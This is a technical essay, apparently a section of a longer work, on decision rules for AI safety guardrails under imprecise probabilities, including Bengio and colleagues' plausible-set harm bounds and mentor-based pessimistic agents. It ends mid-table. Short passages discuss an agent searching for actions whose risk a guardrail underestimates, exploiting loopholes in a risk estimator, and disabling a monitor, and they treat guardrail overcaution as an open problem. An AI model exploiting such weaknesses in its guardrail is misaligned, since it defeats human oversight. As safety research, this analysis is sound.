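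When the only options are to act or to abstain, and abstaining is worth zero, these three rules always agree.

| Rule | Range entirely below t | Range contains t | Range entirely above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | allow | block | block |
| Maximality | allow | either | block |
| E-admissibility | allow | either | block |
| Interval dominance | allow | either | block |

For the patch, with a range of 0.00053 to 0.0021, Γ-maximin blocks deployment and the other rules permit either blocking or allowing it. That may accurately reflect the evidence, but the guardrail must still do one or the other, so it needs a further rule for these cases. Always blocking gives the same result as Γ-maximin, while always allowing lets through actions whose risk may be far above the cutoff. Deciding by a best estimate brings back the hard rule. Referring the case to a person avoids all three problems but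 takes that person's time.

The rules can disagree when there are more options. In an example by Troffaes, a coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, and the options include a sure gain of 2.35, a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Of these three, Γ-maximin selects the sure gain, because the lowest expected values of the bets are 1.2 and 2.28. Maximality keeps all three. E-admissibility drops the sure gain, because the tails bet has a higher expected value when the probability of heads is 0.4 or less, and the other bet does when it is 0.4 or more. Choosing at random, with a 20% chance of taking the tails bet and an 80% chance of taking the other, has an expected value of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads, which is more than the sure gain that Γ-maximin selects.

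A third option can also resolve a case that a guardrail leaves undecided. Suppose the risk of a patch is between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and the company could instead deploy it on only the 20% of its servers that need it most. Limited deployment gives 40% of the benefit and caps the possible loss at 200 units. Full deployment is worth between −0.5 and 0.5 units, and limited deployment between 0.1 and 0.3. All four rules now reject abstaining, and Γ-maximin selects limited deployment.

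Interval dominance can fail to eliminate a worse option when abstaining is risky too. Suppose harm is a loss of 1,000 units, its probability is between 0.001 and 0.003 if the system abstains, and acting always adds 0.0005 to that probability. Acting gains 1 unit and adds an expected loss of 0.5, so it is better by 0.5 units under every distribution, and maximality selects it. But the expected value ranges from −2.5 to −0.5 for acting and from −3 to −1 for abstaining, and because these ranges overlap, interval dominance keeps both options. A guardrail that compares the harm from answering with the harm from abstaining should therefore calculate a range for the difference instead of comparing two separate ranges.

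### How much of the jump remains

The upper probability is not especially sensitive to errors. If the probability of harm under each distribution in the set changes by at most 0.00001, the highest of those probabilities also changes by at most 0.00001. In the ε-contamination set, changing p by some amount changes the upper probability by 1 − ε times that amount.

The jump remains because comparing the upper probability with t is still a hard rule, applied to a different number. With ε = 0.0002, an estimate of 0.00080 gives an upper probability just under 0.001, and the guardrail allows the action. An estimate of 0.00081 gives about 0.00101, and the guardrail blocks it. The upper probability itself can also jump if distributions suddenly enter or leave the set, which can happen when the set includes only theories with enough posterior weight.

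Rules that can leave a case undecided are more promising. If the range is 0.0004 wide, shifting the whole range by 0.0001 can change "allow" to "undecided", or "undecided" to "block", but it can't change "allow" to "block". This helps only if the guardrail does something between allowing and blocking in undecided cases. Suppose it sends them to a reviewer who always decides correctly, and each review loses 0.1 units. As long as the range contains the true risk, a small error near either boundary loses about 0.1 units. With a margin of 0.0002 and no reviewer, a small error can lose 0.2 units.

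### Weighting distributions gradually

A distribution is either in a credal set or outside it, so one inside can determine the decision by itself, while one just outside has no influence. Economists have developed models in which distributions can count to different degrees.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use a weighted average. The decision maker gives each distribution π a weight, finds the option's expected utility under each π, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the results using the weights. The score of an option f is

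E_μ φ( E_π u(f) ),

where μ contains the weights and u measures the utility of outcomes. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with an average probability. If φ is concave, which means that it gets flatter as expected utility rises, distributions under which the option does badly count for more than their weight. The model thus separates the uncertainty itself, described by μ, from the person's attitude to it, described by φ.

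Suppose one distribution gives an action a risk of 0.0005, which makes it worth 0.5 units, and a second distribution gives it a risk of 0.003, which makes it worth −2. Γ-maximin rules out the action if the set includes the second distribution, however implausible that distribution is. With φ(x) = −e^(−x) and a weight of 1% on the second distribution, acting is as good as a certain gain of about 0.39 units. Adding the second distribution therefore lowers the action's score by about 0.11, compared with 2.5 under Γ-maximin.

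But the guardrail still has to choose whichever option scores higher. In this example, it allows the action when the rival's weight is 5.7% and blocks it at 5.9%. At the switching point, the average risk is about 0.00065 and the action's ordinary expected value is about 0.35 units, so a tiny change in the weight can still lose more than a third of the benefit. Making φ more concave moves the switching point closer to zero, and Γ-maximin is the extreme case.

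Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep the worst case but add a penalty for each distribution. The score of an option is the lowest value, over all distributions π, of

E_π u(f) + penalty(π).

Less plausible distributions get larger penalties, so an implausible one affects the score only if the option does very badly under it. If the rival in the example has a penalty of 1, its total is −1 and the guardrail blocks the action. If the penalty is 3, its total is 1, so the lowest value is 0.5, from the main distribution, and the guardrail allows the action. The decision changes abruptly at a penalty of 2. Γ-maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

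These preferences include another special case that suits small probabilities better than ε-contamination does. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences, which economists use widely in macroeconomics and finance, set the penalty at θ times the relative entropy, a measure of how far a distribution departs from a reference estimate. For an action with benefit b and possible loss c, the guardrail then allows reference estimates below

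(e^(b/θ) − 1) / (e^(c/θ) − 1).

With b = 1 and c = 1,000, this limit is about 0.00058 for θ = 1,000 and 0.00031 for θ = 500. A smaller θ means more caution, but the limit never reaches zero because the worst case multiplies the odds of harm by e^(c/θ), or about 2.7 for θ = 1,000, instead of adding a fixed amount. The penalty also offsets part of the increase. There is still a jump at the new limit.

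### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have ranges of probability, because there is no acceptable rule for making decisions with a range. Suppose someone offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other, and announces both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so a person who cares only about money shouldn't refuse both.

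Anyone with a single probability of rain will avoid that mistake, because Bet A is favourable if the probability is below 60%, Bet B is favourable if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. But if the probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality and E-admissibility, each bet is then optional when considered on its own, so a person can refuse both.

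A stricter rule might prevent this, such as one that requires betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. Elga objects that such a rule defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 45%, it is odd to insist that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45.

Other repairs treat refusing Bet A as a reason to take Bet B. The refusal might narrow the person's range of probabilities, commit them to a plan, or make a second refusal irrational as part of a sequence. Elga answers that refusing a bet provides no evidence about rain, and that someone who has refused Bet A faces the same payoffs from Bet B as if Bet A had never been offered. If they care only about money, the earlier refusal shouldn't matter. Some philosophers disagree because they think an earlier plan can bind a rational person.

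Γ-maximin turned out to be a counterexample. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that a person who follows it and thinks ahead will take both bets. After taking Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5, while keeping Bet A alone risks an expected loss. After refusing Bet A, the person would refuse Bet B too and get nothing, so the first decision is effectively a choice between $5 and nothing. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich also point out that a rule of this kind rules out refusing both bets.

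The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele instead think it can be legitimate to refuse both bets, and that they note the rule in the counterexample gives counterintuitive results in other problems. They also argue that Elga's reasoning would prove too much, since it would equally rule out goods that can't be ranked against each other. Even if no decision rule were satisfactory, a range of probabilities could still correctly describe what someone believes.

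The concession about Γ-maximin matters less for a guardrail, which usually evaluates one action at a time. The worst expected value of Bet A alone is −$5 and that of Bet B alone is −$7.50, so a guardrail that doesn't account for later bets rejects both. Similarly, if one change to a data centre is risky when demand rises and another is risky when it falls, a guardrail that uses the worst case for each would block both, even if making them together were safe. Designers can avoid this by having the guardrail evaluate the changes together.

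The argument does not count against a range that represents computational error, such as the interval around Q's estimate. Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and he says it poses no problem for theories about how people who are not perfectly rational should use ranges.

### Dilation

New evidence usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen it. If the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, statisticians call this dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published an analysis of dilation in 1993, and *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision.

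In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about a claim X. Someone who knows whether X is true writes the true one of "X" and "not X" on the heads side of a fair coin, writes the other on the tails side, and covers up the original faces. Before you toss the coin, the probability of heads is 1/2. You toss it and it lands with "X" on top. The coin has then landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be the same if "not X" had landed on top.

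Dilation can easily make a guardrail block a request it would otherwise allow. Suppose designers apply ε-contamination, with ε = 0.0002, to a model that covers both the harm from a request and the last digit of its serial number. In the model, the estimated risk is 0.0005, all ten digits are equally likely, and the digit is independent of harm. Before the guardrail reads the digit, the upper probability of harm is about 0.0007, so it would allow the request. If the digit is 7, the worst distribution in the set puts the whole contamination of 0.0002 on harmful requests whose serial numbers end in 7. Because only about a tenth of requests have that digit, the upper probability rises to about 0.0025, as it would for any other digit, and the guardrail blocks the request.

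This conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single probability distribution. Under Γ-maximin, free information can lower a decision's value. The request has a worst-case value of about 0.3 units before the guardrail reads the digit, but afterwards the guardrail abstains and gets nothing. By that standard, the designers should pay up to that amount to keep the digit hidden from the guardrail. Elga's errata mention the same problem, that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

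Joyce answers by treating a credal set as a committee. In White's example, seeing "X" should count as evidence for heads to a member who thinks X is likely, and as evidence for tails to one who thinks it is unlikely. Every member responds sensibly, and the wide range only reflects their disagreement. Bradley and Steele add that seeing "X" and seeing "not X" lead to different sets of distributions, even though both give a range of 0 to 1 for heads. They also argue that Good's result partly holds for credal sets.

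These are reasonable defences of dilation as an account of belief, but they don't help a guardrail that uses only the upper probability. A practical remedy is to leave out every distribution in which the serial number is related to harm, so that reading the digit changes nothing. The designers must then decide in advance which facts are irrelevant, which is easy for serial numbers but much harder for the details of a chemical synthesis. They also can't count on more data to solve the problem. *Divisive conditioning* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1997) shows that dilation can persist in some statistical models as the amount of data grows without limit.

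### Where to put the edges

The edges of a credal set can be as arbitrary as a single estimate. In the software patch example, the hard rule allowed the patch with a prior of 0.9% and blocked it with a prior of 1%. A guardrail that uses the upper probability likewise allows the patch if its range of priors ends at 0.9% and blocks it if the range ends at 1%. If the evidence is too weak to choose between 0.9% and 1% as a single prior, it is probably also too weak to choose between them as the upper end of a range.

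One could represent doubt about the set's edges with a set of sets, but the outer set would have edges too. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks it is better to stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's pragmatic answer is to use only as much complexity as the problem needs. For example, someone predicting tides has to include the moon's gravity, which someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore. For a guardrail, this suggests moving the edges and checking whether the decision changes. If moving an edge from 0.9% to 1% reverses the decision, the set hasn't removed the sensitivity that worried the designers.

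Choosing the widest possible range doesn't work either. Each passed test divides the odds of a fault by 9.5. If the prior range ends at 99%, six independent passed tests bring the upper probability below 0.001, and if it ends at 99.9%, seven are enough. But if the range includes 100%, no number of passed tests will lower the upper probability, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a natural result of starting with no information, and pointed out that a slightly narrower range can still change with evidence. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets.

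Training a model to report honest ranges is also harder than training it to report single probabilities. For single probabilities, developers can use a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual probability. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that scores ranges with a single number has this property. Designers will therefore probably have to set the ends of the ranges by judgement, or by measuring how far off similar past estimates were.

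## Worst-case bounds over plausible world models

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that mostly uses data to decide which distributions belong in the credal set. The guardrail starts with many theories, each a probabilistic model of what the system will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. It calculates each theory's posterior probability, drops the theories that the data have made implausible, and takes the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories. It blocks the action if that probability is above the cutoff.

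They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the other estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate instead, the true risk can't exceed it. A theory's posterior probability determines whether it is plausible enough to be represented on the committee.

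Suppose a company wants to migrate a database. The migration has a benefit of 1 and a data loss would cost 20, so the cutoff is 1/20, or 0.05. Three theories about the migration software are still in play:

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of data loss |
|---|---|---|
| A: the software is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B: it sometimes drops a connection | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C: it corrupts files on older servers | 0.02 | 0.5 |

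The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.01 = 0.0125, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the migration. If C is true, the real risk is ten times the cutoff and the migration loses 9 units in expectation.

### A bound for independent data

The simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The posterior then concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, provided that this theory had a positive prior and that the theories are distinct and countable. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under that theory.

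The proof uses the fact that once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only if it gives a higher probability of harm. The guardrail therefore picks either the true theory or one that gives at least as high a probability of harm. For the migration, the products are 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.01, so the guardrail picks theory C, gets a bound of 0.5 and blocks the migration.

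The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and learning the rate of a rare harm takes a lot. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds of the true theory against a rival by the relative entropy between them. If the true rate of harm is 0.002, a rival puts it at 0.001, and they agree about everything else, each observation adds only about 0.0004 on average. Starting from even odds, it takes about 12,000 observations to reach odds of 100 to 1.

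An AI agent's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next and it changes its actions as it learns. Bengio and colleagues consider the independence assumption unrealistic and prove separate results without it.

### How far the true theory can fall

With dependent data, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory. But with probability at least 1 − β, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below β times its prior. For example, if its prior is 0.2 and β is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.01.

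The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which starts at 1/0.2 = 5 in this example and would have to reach 100 for the posterior to fall to 0.01. Let w be the current posterior, p the probability that the true theory gives the next observation, and q the average probability over all theories. Bayes' rule changes w to wp/q, so the reciprocal becomes (1/w) × (q/p). Its expected value is the sum of this expression over all possible observations, each weighted by its true probability p. The p cancels, which leaves 1/w times the sum of the q's, and that sum is at most 1. The reciprocal therefore doesn't rise on average.

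By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share price. If the chance were higher, you could make money on average by buying the share and waiting for its price to rise twentyfold.

No stronger guarantee of this kind is possible in general. In one of the paper's examples, the first observation has a probability of 5% under the true theory and 100% under a rival, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. If the true theory has a prior of 1%, one time in twenty its posterior falls to about 0.05% and stays there, because no later observation can distinguish it from the rival.

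### Two bounds for dependent data

This result leads to two bounds on the risk. The weighted bound is the highest value, over all theories, of

(posterior × probability of harm) / (β × prior of the true theory).

With probability at least 1 − β, the true theory's posterior is always at least as large as the denominator. When this holds, the value for the true theory is at least its probability of harm, so the highest value over all theories is also at least that probability.

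The weighted bound is usually too high to be useful. If the true theory's prior is 0.2 and β is 5%, the denominator is 0.01, so C gives the migration a bound of 0.01/0.01 = 1. With a prior of 0.1, the bound would be 2, although no probability can exceed 1. Even if the data had eliminated B and C, A would still give a bound of 0.1, twice the cutoff.

The plausible-set bound is more practical. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and computes a running total of the posteriors. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the running total including that theory, where α is the plausibility cutoff. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. In the example, A's share of the running total is 1, B's is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and C's is 0.02. With α = 0.05 the guardrail keeps A and B, and with α = 0.01 it keeps all three.

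If α is below β times the true theory's prior, the plausible-set bound is at least as high as the true risk with probability at least 1 − β. By the earlier result, with at least this probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below β times its prior, so it stays above α. The running total never exceeds 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set, which then includes the true theory.

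| Rule | Risk of the migration | Decision at a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.0125 | allow |
| Independent-data bound | 0.5 | block |
| Weighted bound (β = 5%, prior 0.2) | 1 | block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.001 | allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.02 | allow |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.5 | block |

A large α can make the worst case less cautious than the average. With α = 0.1, only A remains in the set, and the worst case of 0.001 is less than a tenth of the average risk. The condition on α rules out such a large value for any strong guarantee. Even α = 0.05 is too large to bound the failure probability at 5%, because the true theory would need a prior above 1. With α = 0.01, a prior above 0.2 is enough.

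The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing α means guessing a lower limit for the true theory's prior. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 blog post that proposed this kind of guardrail, Bengio suggests giving each theory a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 20 bits then has a prior of about one in a million. For β = 5%, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and any theory with a posterior above that could block an action by itself. A realistic theory of the world would be far longer than 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text.

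Where the condition holds, the guarantee is unusually strong, because β is the chance that the bound is ever too low, for any action at any time. An AI model can therefore search through a million actions for one whose risk the guardrail underestimates without making such a failure more likely. In the rule for margins, by contrast, β was a share of queries, and the failures could all be among the actions that the guardrail allowed.

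The plausible set may also help against tampering. Consider two theories that differ only in whether harm means damage that occurs or damage that the monitoring system records. While the monitoring works, the theories make the same predictions, so no data can change the odds between them. An average could give most of its weight to the wrong theory, but with a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both until the monitoring first fails. If the theory about actual damage also defines disabling the monitor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

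### The jump at the edge of the set

The plausible-set bound is more sensitive to small changes in the posterior than the average it replaces. When α = 0.02 and theory C has a posterior of 0.0200, C is just inside the set and the bound is 0.5. If 0.0001 of C's weight moves to A, C drops out of the set and the bound falls to 0.02, while the average risk only falls from 0.0125 to 0.01245.

This jump can also lose more value than the jump in a hard rule, because the average risk at the edge of the plausible set can be far from the cutoff. The migration is worth 1 − 20 × 0.0125 = 0.75 units on average, and a shift of 0.0001 in one posterior determines whether the company gets that value. Since the guardrail updates its posteriors after every observation, C could enter and leave the set many times during a long task.

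The edge of the set also depends on how the designer counts theories. Suppose α is 0.015, so that C is in the set. If the designer splits C into two versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the risk, each with a posterior of 0.01, both drop out and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The guarantee is still valid in principle, because splitting a theory also lowers its prior and so requires a smaller α. But a designer who chose α before the split could easily miss this.

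The weighted bound has no such edge, because a theory's influence fades gradually as its posterior falls. With a denominator of 0.01, moving 0.0001 of posterior weight from C to A lowers the bound by 0.005, from 1 to 0.995, and the guardrail still blocks the migration at this level. The independent-data bound uses the same products, but only to choose a theory, so it can still jump. If C's posterior fell below about 0.0032, C's product would be smaller than B's, and the bound would drop from 0.5 to 0.02.

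### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulated bandit problem where they could calculate the posteriors exactly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. This one has 10 arms, each described by 10 features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent knows the arms' features but not the list. Each possible list is a theory, and the agent starts by treating all 1,024 as equally likely.

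The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, which the researchers set near the average reward of a typical best arm. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers meant this to resemble a conflict between a user's profits and safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The agent chooses at random among the arms that the guardrail allows, favouring those with higher estimated rewards.

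The experiments ran for 10,000 episodes in each setting, with four kinds of guardrail. One used the average risk, one the independent-data bound and one the plausible-set bound. The fourth used the risk under the true theory, which would not be known in practice, to show how well a guardrail with perfect knowledge could do.

Even the cheating guardrail needed a low enough cutoff to prevent nearly all explosions. With a cutoff of 0.1, its death rate was high because the small risks it permitted added up over 25 steps. The guardrail that used the average had no deaths at low cutoffs, but at higher ones it had frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

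The results for the plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on α:

- With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at a cutoff of 0.1 the agent died so early that its reward began to fall.
- With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, even at higher cutoffs, so both deaths and rewards were low.
- With α in between, it performed much like the average. Depending on the setting, it sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite.

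The guardrail based on the independent-data bound was about as cautious as the one based on the plausible set with a low α, although the game violates that bound's assumptions.

These results are not encouraging for the worst-case approach. The true list has a prior of about 0.001, so a guarantee with β = 5% requires α below about 0.00005. At α = 0.001 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing. So the values of α that allowed useful behaviour were probably too high for a meaningful guarantee, and at those values the plausible set had no clear advantage over the average. The worst-case approach might do better in a longer game, because 25 noisy rewards can't eliminate many theories.

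In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, and the researchers ignored explosions. When α was large, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But at these values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less. A designer who tests such a guardrail should therefore measure separately how often it underestimates the risk of dangerous actions.

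### When the true theory is missing

All the bounds assume that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. Bengio's blog post argues that if a trained approximation includes a false theory of disaster, the guardrail only becomes more cautious. He considers missing a plausible theory the really serious danger, because the guardrail can then be confidently wrong about harm. If C were missing from the migration example, the worst case would be 0.02 for any small α, and the guardrail would allow the migration.

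More data may not reveal the gap. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories on the list give heads a 60% chance and a 40% chance. Bengio and colleagues show that the odds between two such theories follow a random walk, so the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other. With independent data, some of the results still hold if "the true theory" means the theories on the list that are closest to the truth, but the guardrail then bounds the risk under those theories, not the actual risk.

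As a remedy, Bengio proposes making sure that the system considers every theory humans have put forward, for instance by having it read the scientific literature. The guardrail should then find any plausible human theory that predicts harm, and any theories it missed would be ones that humans had missed too. This standard is reasonable for a familiar kind of chemistry, but less so for an action nobody has tried.

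Another remedy is to allow incomplete theories. In infra-Bayesianism, a single hypothesis can be a set of possibilities without probabilities, such as "the server may respond in any way within these limits". The agent then chooses the option with the best worst case, as under Γ-maximin. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends this approach when the agent's models may all be wrong, or when the environment may react to the agent's policy. The approach doesn't require an exactly correct theory, but the designer still has to choose limits wide enough to include what actually happens.

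In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by guaranteeing safety only relative to the posterior, and leave open whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. A posterior probability of harm is an average over theories, so in the migration example it would be 0.0125. A margin for computational error wouldn't change the decision unless it exceeded 0.0375. The newer guarantee is therefore easier to satisfy, but it no longer protects against harm in cases where a minority theory turns out to be right.

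### Calculating the bound

The most common objection will probably be that the guardrail needs a Bayesian oracle, a system that returns correct posteriors, and that building one is the hard part. One of the paper's co-authors anticipated and agreed with this objection in an Alignment Forum post, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*. The co-author also accepted that such an oracle probably requires progress on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof that a system is safe. The 2026 paper on the Predictor claims only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge, because a neural network may hold beliefs that it can't express as statements.

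Bengio and colleagues say that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The set's size is limited, but the limit can be very high. When the leading theory has a posterior of 0.9, a plausibility cutoff of 0.01 admits at most 11 theories. With the cutoff of about 0.00000005 needed for a 20-bit theory, the limit is about 2 million. The guardrail would have to find the most pessimistic of these theories each time an agent proposed an action.

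They suggest training a neural network to propose plausible theories that predict harm, so that most of the computation happens before the system is in use. They would also like bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the true posteriors with more computation but no more data, so safety could improve as computing power increases.

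A search that overlooks a pessimistic theory has the same effect as leaving that theory off the list. The plausible set also depends on the posteriors, so with α near 0.00000005, an error of that size in one posterior can remove the true theory from the set. The bound therefore resists searching only if the estimates are exact. Bengio and colleagues don't yet have a way to correct for these errors, and they ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

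### Limiting overcaution with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories fit even a very large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a theory might match all past observations but predict a disaster the first time anyone uses a new file format. Data about the old formats will never refute it. Bengio and colleagues ask whether one can limit how much such theories restrict an agent, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

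*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that tries to earn reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of screening another system's actions. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps adding the most probable ones until together they hold more than a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. Cohen and Hutter call this share the agent's level of pessimism. The agent then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

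At each step, the agent may let the mentor act for it. To decide, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward is higher than its own worst-case reward plus a random positive amount, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

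They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. For any such event, there is a world model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so the weight of this second model stays a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the second model in its set, causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

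The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − pessimism) / (k × w),

where w is the true model's prior and k is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. With w = 0.2, k = 0.5 and 95% pessimism, the limit is 0.05/0.1, or 50%. Reducing it to 5% takes 99.5% pessimism. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the true model has a higher weight when the agent takes over.

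Harmless events also have doomsday twins, which are world models where the event makes the reward fall to zero. A very pessimistic agent therefore refuses to be the first to use a new file format, just as it refuses to be the first to delete the backups. If the mentor uses the format and the reward doesn't fall to zero, that rules out the twin and the agent can use the format too. The agent can therefore be less cautious about events that the mentor has already tried safely.

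Two successful demonstrations could be enough for the guardrail to allow the database migration. With α = 0.01, the guardrail blocks it because of theory C, which gives a 50% chance of data loss. If an engineer performs one comparable migration without losing data, C's posterior falls from 0.02 to about 0.0101, so C stays in the set. After a second success it falls to about 0.005, C drops out, and the guardrail allows the migration. But if C is true, the engineer has a 75% chance of losing data in at least one of the two demonstrations. Unless the mentor knows something the guardrail doesn't, the method just moves the risk from the agent to the mentor.

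Theories that predict smaller risks take many more demonstrations to refute. If C predicted a risk of 0.06, just above the cutoff, the engineer would need 12 successes. With a cutoff of 0.001, and predicted risks of 0.002 from C and 0.0001 from the other theories, the engineer would need about 370. Mentors can therefore refute a theory that predicts near-certain disaster more easily than one that predicts a risk slightly above the cutoff.

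Cohen and Hutter's results have serious practical limits. They show what happens eventually but not how long it takes, and the agent can be computed in practice only when its class of models is very simple. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives margins that keep an agent's decisions about when to defer correct even when its predictions are only approximately right. It also gives a counterexample in which correct decisions about deferring are not enough to avoid a specified event in every task.

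*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) achieves similar pessimism without a set of plausible models. The agent sees rewards close to the highest it considers possible, so an unfamiliar situation can hardly be better than what it already has and could be much worse. It averages over its models and defers to a mentor at random times and whenever it loses confidence that rewards will stay high. The paper proves that the agent does nearly as well as the best of several mentors while consulting them less and less often. Because the agent averages, no model can suddenly block an action by entering a plausible set, but the agent still needs a rule for deciding when its confidence is too low.

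Access to a mentor can also replace Bayesian inference altogether. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true model and a posterior that can be computed. They assume instead that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, in the worst case, an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, their algorithm's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment,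 and show that the average regret still approaches zero.

The similarity assumption is plausible for driving, where a slightly different road usually calls for about the same steering. It is harder to defend for chemistry, where changing one ingredient can turn a safe recipe into a deadly one. A designer would then need a similarity measure that puts those two recipes far apart, which requires knowing in advance which differences are dangerous.

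## Separate thresholds for blocking and releasing

A guardrail that checks the same task repeatedly can stop and restart it many times. Hysteresis prevents most of these reversals by using two thresholds. The guardrail starts blocking when the estimate reaches an upper threshold and releases the task only when the estimate falls to a lower one. Between the two, it keeps its previous decision. Many household thermostats work this way. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, so that it doesn't click on and off every few seconds.

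Suppose a software migration runs in steps, and the guardrail checks it before each one. The true risk is 0.00095 at every step, and the estimates are off by up to 0.0001. The table compares two rules. The hard rule has a single cutoff of 0.001, and the other rule blocks at 0.001 and releases at 0.00075.

| Check | Estimate | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00093 | allow | allow |
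| 2 | 0.00102 | block | block |
| 3 | 0.00097 | allow | block |
| 4 | 0.00104 | block | block |
| 5 | 0.00091 | allow | block |
| 6 | 0.00101 | block | block |
| 7 | 0.00096 | allow | block |
| 8 | 0.00088 | allow | block |

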